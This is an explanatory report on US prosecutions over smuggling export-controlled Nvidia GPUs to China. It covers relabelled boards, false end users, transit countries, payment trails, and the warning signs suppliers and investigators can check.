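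Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well". The process did work in this case, partly because English included a Hong Kong businessman on the email thread. But if the allegations against Geng and Yang are true, ALX was buying H100s from Super Micro during the same months by naming false end users. ALX's orders were probably smaller, and there may have been nothing in them that raised questions.

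In early 2024 BIS received an anonymous email alleging that English's company was taking part, or trying to take part, in transshipment to China. As far as is known, this email started the criminal investigation, not the supplier's suspicions. The sender attached screenshots of emails about the deal between English, Zheng and others, according to CRN, so the sender had either been on the thread or knew someone who had. The emails gave agents names and a plan, but not necessarily proof that all three men knew the plan was illegal.

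Much of the evidence of knowledge came two years later. On 13 February 2026 border officers and HSI agents stopped Kelly at Newark airport as he arrived from Rome, and kept his laptop and phone. The phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", in which the three men had discussed the purchases. Prosecutors filed their complaints five weeks after the stop.

The messages are most damaging to Kelly and Zheng, whose exchange is hard to read as innocent. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a note to potential partners in which he called China "a banned country for distribution" and mentioned profits of millions of dollars per order. Zheng told him to take out every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly replied that he had already told other people much the same, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us".

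The evidence against English is more mixed. When Kelly passed on a request for details of his company and its customers, English answered, "I fake these weeks ago." He also signed both certificates. But in another message he wrote that his one condition was that "nothing illegally is going on", and he wanted that in writing because he could not risk losing his partnership with the supplier. His lawyers may well argue that he believed the deal was lawful, while prosecutors can answer that a man with no suspicions would not have asked. The US Department of Justice also argues that all three knew where the chips were going because Zheng had discussed the chips' market value in China with them in the group chat. That is weaker evidence, since people can discuss prices in a country without planning to sell there.

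Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the government asked the court to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The US Department of Justice reported no pleas at that point, and it is unclear how far the case has moved since.

### The first lead in each case

Officials have little reason to disclose what first drew their attention to a scheme. A complaint only has to show probable cause, and Fox wrote in the Texas affidavit that he had not included everything he knew. Agents may also be protecting an informant or a method they want to use again. Officials do sometimes give a hint. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, over more than $300 million worth of servers. When the charges were announced, an FBI official thanked partners in the "private sector" for their help, according to the US Department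 of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Those partners could be a supplier, a bank or a shipping company, and their help may have come well after the investigation began.

The first lead is known in only one of the six American cases below, the one against Zheng, Kelly and English. One case is too few to show which kind of lead works best, and the table omits schemes that nobody detected.

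| Case | Charged | First known lead | Other early clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, California | August 2025 | Not known | American officers could not find the declared buyer in Singapore; the date of the check is not known |
| Tampa, Florida | 2025 | Not known | None known |
| Texas | 2025 | Not known | Agents were already investigating when they heard about pallets of GPUs in New Jersey on about 10 May 2025 (Fox) |
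| Super Micro, New York | March 2026 | Not known | None known |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | March 2026 | Anonymous email to BIS, early 2024 (CRN) | The supplier questioned the order in January 2024 |
| Earthmade, California | October 2026 | Not known | Unnamed private-sector partners helped at some stage (US Department of Justice) |

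## The Texas case over H100 and H200 chips

American officials can do little about a server once it is abroad. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that federal prosecutors in Houston ran with BIS, HSI and the FBI, agents reached many of the GPUs while they were still in New Jersey, where they could interview warehouse staff, send in an undercover agent and seize the crates. One defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty, and much of the account of his orders comes from his admissions. Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan have pleaded not guilty, so the account of the New Jersey warehouse relies on agents' sworn complaints.

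### Alan Hsu's orders from Lenovo

Hsu, a naturalised American who lives near Houston, founded a company called Hao Global in 2014 and left it idle for ten years. In October 2024 he began using it to buy GPUs, operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. His supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with head offices in Beijing and North Carolina that also sells Nvidia hardware for data centres. In his plea agreement, Hsu admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, The Wire China reported. Two Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries in China, Taiwan and South-East Asia.

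The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. Covering Katy News reported that he travelled to North Carolina on 12 November to inspect the boards, and then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". A courier took them from Lenovo's distribution centre to New York, and they then went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

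The second, much larger order was for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at a price of $55.6 million. The customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. He named an AI company in Thailand as the end user.

The Wire China traced Fortune Global to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. The registration for Fortune Global's website used a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in a regulatory filing. On paper, however, a man named Wang Lei owns all of Fortune Global. Shengda did not answer the reporters' questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after they asked.

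Hsu and Lenovo split the second order into three parts. The first was 32 baseboards, which BIS agents stopped in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. The shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Covering Katy News reported 32 chips, but 32 baseboards fits the order better. The baseboards would have held 256 GPUs, worth nearly $6 million.

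Hsu paid $22,500 per H100 in the first order, with eight GPUs on each baseboard. The second order averages about $23,170 per GPU. If the H100 boards still cost $180,000 each, the H200 boards cost $188,000, or $23,500 per GPU, which is surprisingly little more for the newer chip. The whole $160 million agreement comes to roughly $23,000 per chip. These prices make the invoice in the Los Angeles case look even odder, because ALX's $28.4 million would have bought more than 1,200 H100s at Hsu's price rather than 200.

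The $160 million is the value of what Hsu agreed to buy, and far less left the country. He paid about $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, Covering Katy News reported. (Fox put the purchases at $60 million or more.) Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said law enforcement had prevented the export of about $100 million worth more, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*. Most of that must be hardware Hsu had ordered but not yet paid for, rather than hardware agents seized.

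Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025. On 10 October he and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export information activities (filing false export data), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The court kept the pleas sealed until December. Hsu agreed to cooperate, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

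### Turning GPUs into "adapters"

After losing the Atlanta shipment, Hsu changed his route. On 14 March he scheduled another pickup from his supplier's distribution centre, and the GPUs reached a warehouse in New York the next day. Fox wrote that a Chinese logistics firm had asked for them to be sent there. It is unclear whether Lenovo knew by then that BIS had stopped its customer's previous shipment 18 days earlier.

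The network allegedly relabeled its goods in the New York area before export, because a customs officer who opened a box would otherwise have seen Nvidia's name on the boards, whatever the declaration said. BIS agent Christopher O'Neill, who swore the complaint against Gong in December 2025, reconstructed the method largely from a Chinese-language group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses".

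On 29 April a user called "4.32" asked for dimensions so that two labels could cover a GPU's barcode and the Nvidia trademark. Somebody then had labels printed with new barcodes and the brand name SANDKYAN. Each baseboard got eight of these, apparently one for each GPU. The workers also put new stickers on the outer boxes, with invented serial numbers and the description "Adapter Group", and covered the anti-tampering tape with more tape. On 29 April, a member of the chat reported finishing 60 units in a day, which O'Neill took to mean 60 baseboards. The labels were inconsistent, with one set giving the goods' origin as China and another as Taiwan.

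A New York shipping company then declared the goods as adapters that needed no licence, and left the classification number blank. In filings from 12 March until at least 13 May 2025, it listed the destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. The exporter on the forms was a Colorado company, but agents who visited its address found a shared office where nobody had heard of it. The contact person worked for a Shenzhen technology company affiliated with the Hong Kong logistics firm.

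The evidence that the Canadian shipments continued to Hong Kong is partly indirect. Agents found a March bill of lading for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" that named the Hong Kong logistics firm as the final recipient. Nobody opened those boxes before they left. O'Neill inferred that they held Nvidia GPUs because the papers misdescribed them in the same way as the GPUs that Hsu's company had bought and exported. The inference is reasonable because Sandkyan does not seem to exist as a brand.

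The government says Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, hired the workers, known to warehouse staff as "engineers", told them which warehouse to go to and paid them in cash or by cheque. On 4 May, Gong wrote in a message that 26 "commodities" would be labelled the following week. He is a former IBM engineer whose company provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses, according to The Wire China.

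Much of the case against him depends on one of these workers, whom O'Neill calls Engineer-1. Engineer-1 told agents he had relabelled GPUs for Gong four or five times and had used Gong's car to get there. Defence lawyers will probably point out that he had a reason to please the government, since agents had arrested him for entering the country illegally from Mexico. But the group chat supports his account of the work.

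Gong's knowledge of the destination is harder to establish. Engineer-1 said that Gong never explained the purpose of the labels. Engineer-1 suspected that "it was not a good thing" because he had watched videos about the export restrictions, but his suspicion is weak evidence of what Gong knew. A second chat, which included Gong, is better evidence. Its name referred to a label-changing service for the Hong Kong logistics firm, which suggests he knew that the client was in Hong Kong. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for covering the trademark on a $20,000 chip.

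Running the operation in the United States was risky. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme went through a country where law enforcement is much more active. Relabelling added to the risk of getting caught, because the network had to leave expensive goods in a warehouse for days, let outside workers handle them, and share photographs and addresses in a chat of 20 to 30 people.

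### The New Jersey warehouse

Around 10 May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China. That day they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey. He told them that 14 pallets were already there, 26 more were coming, and two engineers would arrive on 12 May. The representative may have been the source of the tip, though Fox did not identify the source. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". He supports a bill in Congress that would improve incentives to report export violations.

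An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited the warehouse on 12 May and found two men sticking SANDKYAN labels over Nvidia's. The agent said he had thought they were there to test the products. Engineer-1 replied that the products had no problems and that the labels were for "export purposes". When the agent asked about the export issues, Engineer-1 said they should not discuss them.

The agent returned with a colleague the next day. The newly delivered pallets included servers with A100 baseboards but came with almost no paperwork. One invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, and two bills of lading from discarded packaging named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. At least some of the goods had therefore come from a supplier other than Hsu. The agents took all the GPUs to a government-controlled warehouse.

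The network did not realise that the government had the goods. Members of the client's group chat asked Engineer-1 for surveillance footage and the licence plates of the vehicles that had removed the servers. A second Colorado company sent a legal demand to the warehouse's owner. On 20 May the undercover agent began exchanging messages with a man who thought the agent had stolen the GPUs. The man offered to pay for their return, and the two agreed on $1 million, about 3 per cent of what Fox says the baseboards and servers were worth.

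The money was to go to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. The man wanted a fake invoice to justify the payment, and he insisted on an inspection before paying. The inspection gave agents the names of six inspectors and a chance to watch them work.

The inspectors came on 27 May with instructions in English and Mandarin. They had photographs of baseboards under both the Nvidia and SANDKYAN labels, and an inventory of the missing goods that included 91 H200 baseboards. They opened every box and checked the contents. The man then sent the agent screenshots of a $1 million transfer. The agent confirmed that the money had arrived but said it was too late in the day to load the cargo.

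Three lorries arrived the next morning. BIS agents came too, and this time they detained the goods openly. A member of the network's group chat told the others to dissolve the chat and "Delete everyone." By then the agents had the inspectors' names, the payment and the photographs connecting the supposed SANDKYAN adapters to Nvidia's products.

Besides the 91 H200 baseboards, the agents had 20 A100 baseboards, 31 servers, 23 more baseboards whose labels hid the model, and some loose H200s. Fox valued the baseboards and servers at about $30.3 million. The U.S. Department of Justice has claimed seizures of more than $50 million in technology and cash across the operation. The New Jersey goods, the ransom, the Atlanta shipment and a later batch of A100s add up to only about $38 million, so the department's total presumably includes other shipments or a separate value for the loose chips.

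### The case against Benlin Yuan

Yuan, a Canadian citizen born in China, was an executive at Asiacom Americas, a data-centre services company in Sterling, Virginia. Its Beijing parent's clients include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to The Wire China. The government says he joined the conspiracy on 21 May 2025, eight days after agents removed the GPUs. He is therefore accused of helping others who were trying to get the GPUs back, not of moving them to New Jersey.

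On 21 May a senior employee of the Beijing parent added Yuan to a chat about recovering the equipment. Another described the Hong Kong logistics firm as the parent's "best friend". When someone asked whether the company could pay the $1 million, Yuan replied that the amount was large and difficult. But he sent the names of six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for Asiacom Americas. A member of the chat asked him to make sure that the inspectors did not reveal where the goods were going or mention "[our] end in China", and Yuan answered, "Alright."

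That exchange is probably the strongest evidence against him, because in it he agreed to hide the Chinese connection. The messages after the seizure are more ambiguous. On 28 May he asked how the Hong Kong firm was related to the goods, and wrote that the company needed to work out its response quickly, "based on the facts". His lawyers could argue that he would not have needed to ask if he had already known about the smuggling.

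The network then began inventing an ownership history for the GPUs. In early June Yuan's superiors circulated possible chains of sale in which a Singapore company had bought the GPUs and sold them to the second Colorado company, which had leased them to Asiacom Americas. One document listed the weaknesses in this story. The Colorado firm was a shell that would not survive close scrutiny, so it might need a simple website. The story also did not explain 100 H200s that belonged to another owner, and someone would have to supply the missing contracts and invoices.

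Yuan replied in a voice message that the dates on some papers would be wrong if his company became the customer. He asked whether it wouldn't be "quite obvious" if they manipulated the documents. Fox presented this as part of planning a false story, and the government alleges that Yuan directed those discussions. The message can also be read as a warning against the plan. Even if he objected only because he thought the plan would fail, that would still be different from directing it.

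Prosecutors also have evidence from a separate batch of 85 A100s that does not depend on the ransom. On 17 May, after a call with one of his superiors, Yuan gave the address of his Virginia office as a place to store the GPUs. An employee there was cooperating with agents and told them when the GPUs arrived. A man connected to the Shenzhen technology company asked the employee to replace the Nvidia labels with new ones. The employee removed the old labels and gave them to agents, but did not attach false ones. He said he understood that Yuan thought false labels would look suspicious. He based this on his reading of a message from one of Yuan's colleagues, so prosecutors will need more evidence to show what Yuan ordered.

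Agents tracked the GPUs to a warehouse in New Jersey, where the boxes were labeled "Contactor controllers" and addressed to a German company. After the agents' visit, the destination on the paperwork changed to Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment on 6 June, and agents opened the boxes four days later. They valued the 85 A100s at $663,000, or $7,800 each, about a third of what Hsu paid for an H100.

Agents arrested Yuan in Virginia on 28 November 2025 and Gong in New York on 3 December. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries a maximum of 10. Hsu admitted lying to Lenovo and exporting GPUs, but his plea alone does not establish what Gong knew about the labels or why Yuan sent the inspectors. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the two men conspired "independently" with the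 Hong Kong firm, so a jury could accept everything Hsu says and still acquit them.

### Lenovo's and Nvidia's replies

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It said it had a rigorous compliance programme and had cooperated fully with the authorities. Nothing in the court papers suggests Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Hsu's admissions support its claim that he deceived the company.

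It is less clear whether Lenovo should have detected his deception. Hao Global had done no business for a decade before it started ordering GPUs by the thousand, and the named user changed from an American customer to a Thai one between the first two orders. A basic check on the company's history and premises might have raised questions, though neither fact proves smuggling. Grunewald also asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. He pointed out that Nvidia can do everything right and still lose track of its chips if a server maker does not check its customers.

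In *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises sellers to identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for a certificate. Hsu's case supports the first recommendation more strongly than the second, because the written assurances he gave Lenovo were false. Even with a certificate, a seller still has to check whether the named user exists and has any use for the chips.

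Nvidia replied that it sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to follow the export rules, and that it would act on any violations it found. It also argued that smuggled chips are of little use for building data centres, because data centres are large and complex and Nvidia does not repair or support restricted products. Heim agreed that schemes of this size could not supply the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that a leading AI developer needs, but he said research institutions and military users could still run simulations on smaller clusters.

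Nvidia also disputes the military use, and told The Wire China that China has more than enough domestic chips for it. That may be true of the total supply, but it does not explain why the Harbin Institute of Technology still bought its A100 server in 2025. Hsu's first order alone was for enough chips to fill 60 such servers, and those chips were faster than the A100.

### The H200 announcement and what followed

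Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025. On the same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the sales, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The timing was awkward for Ganjei, who had just said the country that controlled these chips would control AI technology. Two-thirds of the GPUs in Hsu's second order were H200s.

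The announcement did not make the earlier exports lawful, and Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still had to enforce the law in force at the time. She also argued that smuggling would remain a problem under a looser policy, because the government cannot track where smuggled chips end up or attach conditions to their use. This is a good answer to the claim that the prosecutions had become pointless, but it gives less support to Ganjei's claim that the chips themselves were dangerous, since the administration had decided that at least some Chinese customers could have them.

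Gong and Yuan were both in custody when prosecutors announced the charges. The Wire China reported that by early 2026 they had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston. It is unclear whether the trial has taken place or either man has changed his plea. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes still described the relabelling as an allegation and gave no outcome. It also mentioned a decision excluding key evidence in one of five chip cases, but did not identify the case.

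Ganjei promised that the charges were "just the beginning" of the operation, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). It is also unclear whether prosecutors have since charged anyone else. In the complaint against Yuan, Fox described five unnamed co-conspirators, most of whom worked for companies in China, where American agents cannot arrest them.

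## False buyers, transit countries and payments in the Tampa and Earthmade cases

The agents in New Jersey could open crates and question workers, but a seller's compliance officer usually has only the order, the customer's answers and the payment to go on. Investigators who arrive after the goods have left start with little more. In the Tampa case, the buyer was supposedly a property company, and a quick look at its business would have raised questions. In the Los Angeles case, the defendant owned Earthmade Computer, a working computer reseller, so its orders would have looked far more normal.

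### Janford Realtor

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that between September 2023 and November 2025 the two men and their associates used the company as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Ho, Li and a third man, Jing Chen, looked for customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. Ho and others allegedly bought the GPUs from several vendors, including an Alabama distributor owned by Brian Raymond. If the Chinese customers came first, the defendants will struggle to argue that they bought the GPUs for someone in the United States or Malaysia and changed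 their plans later.

The first two exports allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which were for ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and for 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors announced they would seek forfeiture of the H200s but did not mention the supercomputers, perhaps because the defendants never received them.

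The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported this as money they "made", but they presumably spent much of it on hardware. At the prices in the Texas case (about $7,800 for an A100 and $23,500 for an H200), the loose chips alone would have cost about $4.3 million. Either the customers had not paid in full for the shipments that agents stopped, or some of the money was not sent by wire from China.

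A vendor who looked Janford up would have found a property company ordering data-centre hardware. This alone proves nothing, because some property companies do build data centres, but a real developer could say which building the hardware was for. In May 2025 Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13. The new name would have suited the orders better, but both A100 exports had already taken place. Company registers normally keep former names, so a compliance officer should check how long a customer has had its current one.

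These checks are useless if the vendor is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege Raymond was. The indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, and Gerut found a LinkedIn profile of his that named the company as Bitworks. The profile also listed him as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company. Corvex said it had no part in the alleged conduct, Raymond had been a consultant, and it had withdrawn its offer to employ him.

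Raymond and Lenovo each sold GPUs to an American company that allegedly exported them. Lenovo's customer has admitted deceiving it, whereas prosecutors have to show that Raymond knew where the GPUs were going. Their public announcement includes little about how he allegedly knew. The seven money-laundering counts against him suggest that they have at least traced payments to him.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Charges |
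|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho, 34, US citizen, Tampa | Co-owner of Janford; found customers and bought GPUs | Conspiracy to violate ECRA; 4 ECRA violations; 3 counts of smuggling; money-laundering conspiracy; 9 counts of money laundering |
| Brian Raymond, 46, US citizen, Huntsville, Alabama | Supplied GPUs through his company | Conspiracy to violate ECRA; 2 ECRA violations; 1 count of smuggling; money-laundering conspiracy; 7 counts of money laundering |
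| Cham Li, 38, Chinese citizen, San Leandro, California | Co-owner of Janford; found customers | Conspiracy to violate ECRA; 1 ECRA violation; 1 count of smuggling; money-laundering conspiracy |
| Jing Chen, 45, Chinese citizen on a student visa, Tampa | Found customers | The same four counts as Li |

Agents arrested all four on 19 November 2025, and Ho and Chen went to a county jail. It is unclear how any of the four has pleaded. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes reported guilty pleas and judgments across five chip cases, including the Tampa case, but the only defendant it named as pleading guilty was Sun, in the Super Micro case. Some of the Tampa defendants may have pleaded guilty or been sentenced.

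### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui, 38, owns Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 and agents arrested him two days later. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought servers worth more than $300 million, shipped them to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, and re-exported them to China without a licence. They charged him with conspiracy to violate ECRA and the EAR, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The two conspiracy counts carry up to 20 years in prison each and the smuggling count up to 10, according to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). Lui was due in court within a day of his arrest, but it is unclear how he pleaded or whether he is in custody.

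Unlike Janford, Earthmade was in the computer hardware business. Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade's website offers a wide range of Super Micro servers and one from Dell, and that the company appears to resell several Nvidia products. A server maker would expect such a customer to order servers and resell them. The Justice Department has not identified the makers, but prosecutors allege that Lui and his associates gave them false documents naming acceptable end users and destinations.

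The paperwork for an order could look ordinary. In January 2024, for example, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged with an associate to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The price was not unusual, at about $281,000 a server, close to the $266,000 that CRN calculated for the Georgia defendants' order a month earlier. The packing list showed that the servers contained controlled GPUs, but exports to most buyers in Malaysia did not then require a licence, so an accurate description of the goods would not have revealed the scheme.

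In March 2024 one of the alleged conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. This is much better evidence of diversion than a missing end user, because it links specific servers to China. It is weaker evidence against Lui, since someone else wrote it two months after the order. It is unclear why the person told an official, though the Malaysian authorities may have asked.

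Earthmade kept receiving payments for months after that email. Between January and October 2024, two Malaysian companies paid it more than $176 million, or about $17.6 million a month. When Kovar called Earthmade the day after Lui's arrest, a recording asked callers to leave a message for "Greg". At $281,000 each, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. A supplier who saw that volume could reasonably have asked who was installing and supporting them, although a small firm can handle large orders if it only passes them on.

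Kovar calls the two Malaysian payers shipping companies, while MyNewsLA calls them companies "involved in shipments". If they were freight firms, their payments are a strong warning sign, because a carrier does not normally buy its cargo. If they were traders that took delivery in Malaysia, the payer and the recipient matched, so the usual check for a mismatch would not have found a problem.

In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI assistant director said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That appears to go further than the charges. The published details of the 27-server order mention only a buyer based in China.

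### How to read a suspicious order

Prosecutors in the American cases describe false or misleading information about five parts of a sale. Most of the entries below are allegations, but Hsu has admitted his part in the Texas case.

| Part of the sale | Examples | Warning sign | Records that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Janford; Hsu's Hao Global, idle for ten years | The customer's history and premises do not fit the order | Company registers, leases, earlier accounts |
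| End user | ALX's missing customer in Singapore; Thai companies in the Georgia case | The seller cannot reach the user except through the buyer | End-user certificate, data-centre contracts, end-use checks |
| Description of the goods | GPUs declared as "adapters" in Texas | Weight, value or serial numbers do not fit the description | Supplier's invoice, packing list, export declaration |
| Place where the goods change hands | Malaysia and Thailand in the Tampa case; Malaysia and Singapore in the Earthmade case | Delivery to a freight firm or warehouse, followed by a quick departure | Bills of lading, foreign customs records |
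| Payment | Wires from China in the Tampa case; Malaysian companies in the Earthmade case | The payer has no stated role, or pays just before the buyer pays the supplier | Bank records, matched to orders by date and amount |

Illegal exports are harder for a supplier to spot when the buyer is American, because the sale looks domestic and the supplier may never see an export document. Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies. American ownership has mattered more since the November 2026 rule, which exempts American-owned recipients from its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A front company would gain a good deal from passing as American-owned, though the reports exporters must file will at least give investigators a list of recipients to check.

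A compliance officer checking an end user's story should contact the user through independently found details, because a false buyer can supply a false reference. The officer can also ask technical questions, which are harder to answer falsely than a form. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 27 such servers would need about 270 kilowatts, plus cooling. A buyer who plans to run them will know which data centre has that capacity and when it can take delivery. A trading firm may have a legitimate reason not to know, but in that case it is not the end user and should identify who is.

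The search investigators need depends on how the exporter lied about the goods. A search of export declarations could find a shipment like Earthmade's, but not the relabelled boards in the Texas case. To find those, investigators would have to search the supplier's sales for customers who had bought hundreds of GPUs, had no data centre and had declared no GPU exports. Serial numbers help with both searches if nobody has covered or changed them.

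Shipping records often stop where the goods change hands. American export records for the 27 servers would have ended in Kuala Lumpur, and another company could then have issued new papers for the journey to China. EconoTimes reported that the papers in a Los Angeles case seemed valid when the shipments left the United States. American investigators therefore need the papers for the onward journey, which foreign customs officers or carriers hold. If servers left Malaysia a few days after arriving, nobody there can have used them for long, whatever use was promised on the certificate.

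The timing of payments can also show that a buyer is only passing money along, as Hsu did with his deposit to Lenovo. In all, Hao Global received more than $50 million in wires from China, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*. Lenovo saw a payment from an American company, while Hao Global's bank could see where the money came from, but a bank would not necessarily know that its customer had promised to keep the goods in the United States.

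Different companies hold most of these clues. The supplier has the end-user certificate, the freight company has the delivery address and the bank has the payer's name, and each may look acceptable alone. Investigators can subpoena these records and compare them, but a supplier can only ask for more information. Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's own due diligence.

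Documents that first appear late are also suspect, like the ownership history that the Texas network allegedly invented after the seizure. Investigators can compare the date on a contract with the date in its computer file, and ask why nobody mentioned the contract when the goods were first stored or shipped.

### What the known cases leave out

The five kinds of deception come from schemes that American prosecutors found and chose to charge. In each of the six cases, agents could arrest at least one defendant in the United States. A Chinese company that bought servers from a distributor in another country without an American accomplice could break the same rules and never appear in an American court. The known cases therefore probably overstate the role of small American buyers.

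The prosecuted cases may also make smugglers look more careless than they are. Prosecutors prefer cases with strong evidence, so the published record is full of people who discussed their plans in group chats or copied the wrong person into an email, and more careful smugglers are less likely to appear in it. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, told FOX 13 that he would be "naive" to think the case was isolated. He is surely right, but no one can work out the number of undetected schemes from the ones that failed.

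Court records leave out honest orders, which makes it hard for a compliance officer to judge how strongly a warning sign suggests smuggling. In an invented example, a supplier receives 10,000 orders, 50 of them from smugglers, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of the smugglers' orders and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Checking for the sign would flag 40 smugglers' orders and about 500 honest ones, so only 7 per cent of the flagged orders would be smuggling. If the officer flagged only orders that also had a second, unrelated sign with the same rates, the share would rise to about 56 per cent. The example shows why a new company or a third-party payment should prompt questions rather than an accusation. Court cases can give a rough idea of how often a sign appears in smugglers' orders, but the officer needs the supplier's own records to find out how often it appears in honest ones.

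Officials' decisions may also have affected which cases were brought. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations. One source said cases had "died inside Commerce", and investigators there reportedly turned to the FBI. If that is true, the court record omits some schemes the government knew about, and these may differ from the rest, for instance in which companies they involved.

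The record is also out of date by the time it becomes public. Almost two years passed between the last Malaysian payment to Earthmade and Lui's indictment, and all the conduct in that case predates the November 2026 rule. Smugglers who relied on Malaysia or Singapore now have a reason to try other countries, so a compliance officer who watches only for the routes in the indictments could easily miss new ones. BIS seems to expect smugglers to move, since the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five and threatens penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

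## The Super Micro case and the deceived inspections

In the largest American chip case, prosecutors in New York allege that a supplier's managers helped a customer deceive the supplier's compliance staff. They brought the case in March 2026 against a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men.

The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, was a senior vice president and sat on the board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which can mean obstructing a federal agency's work by deceit. The maximum sentence is 20 years for the ECRA charge and five years for each of the other two, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring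 To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. News reports of Sun's plea list the offences but not the facts he admitted, so the details of the scheme are still allegations.

### The route through Company-1

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in South-East Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. The indictment mentions three controlled Nvidia chips, the H100, H200 and B200. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence for this.

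American customs officers had less chance of noticing this scheme than the schemes in Texas and Tampa. On the first leg, an established manufacturer was sending its own products to its own premises, so there was probably no need to disguise the goods. The main lie was in documents that named Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro's compliance staff were therefore best placed to catch the lie, followed by any officials who visited Company-1's warehouses.

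The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as AsiaOne reported it. Company-1 became one of Super Micro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in the fiscal fourth quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026).

### What the $2.5 billion and the $510 million measure

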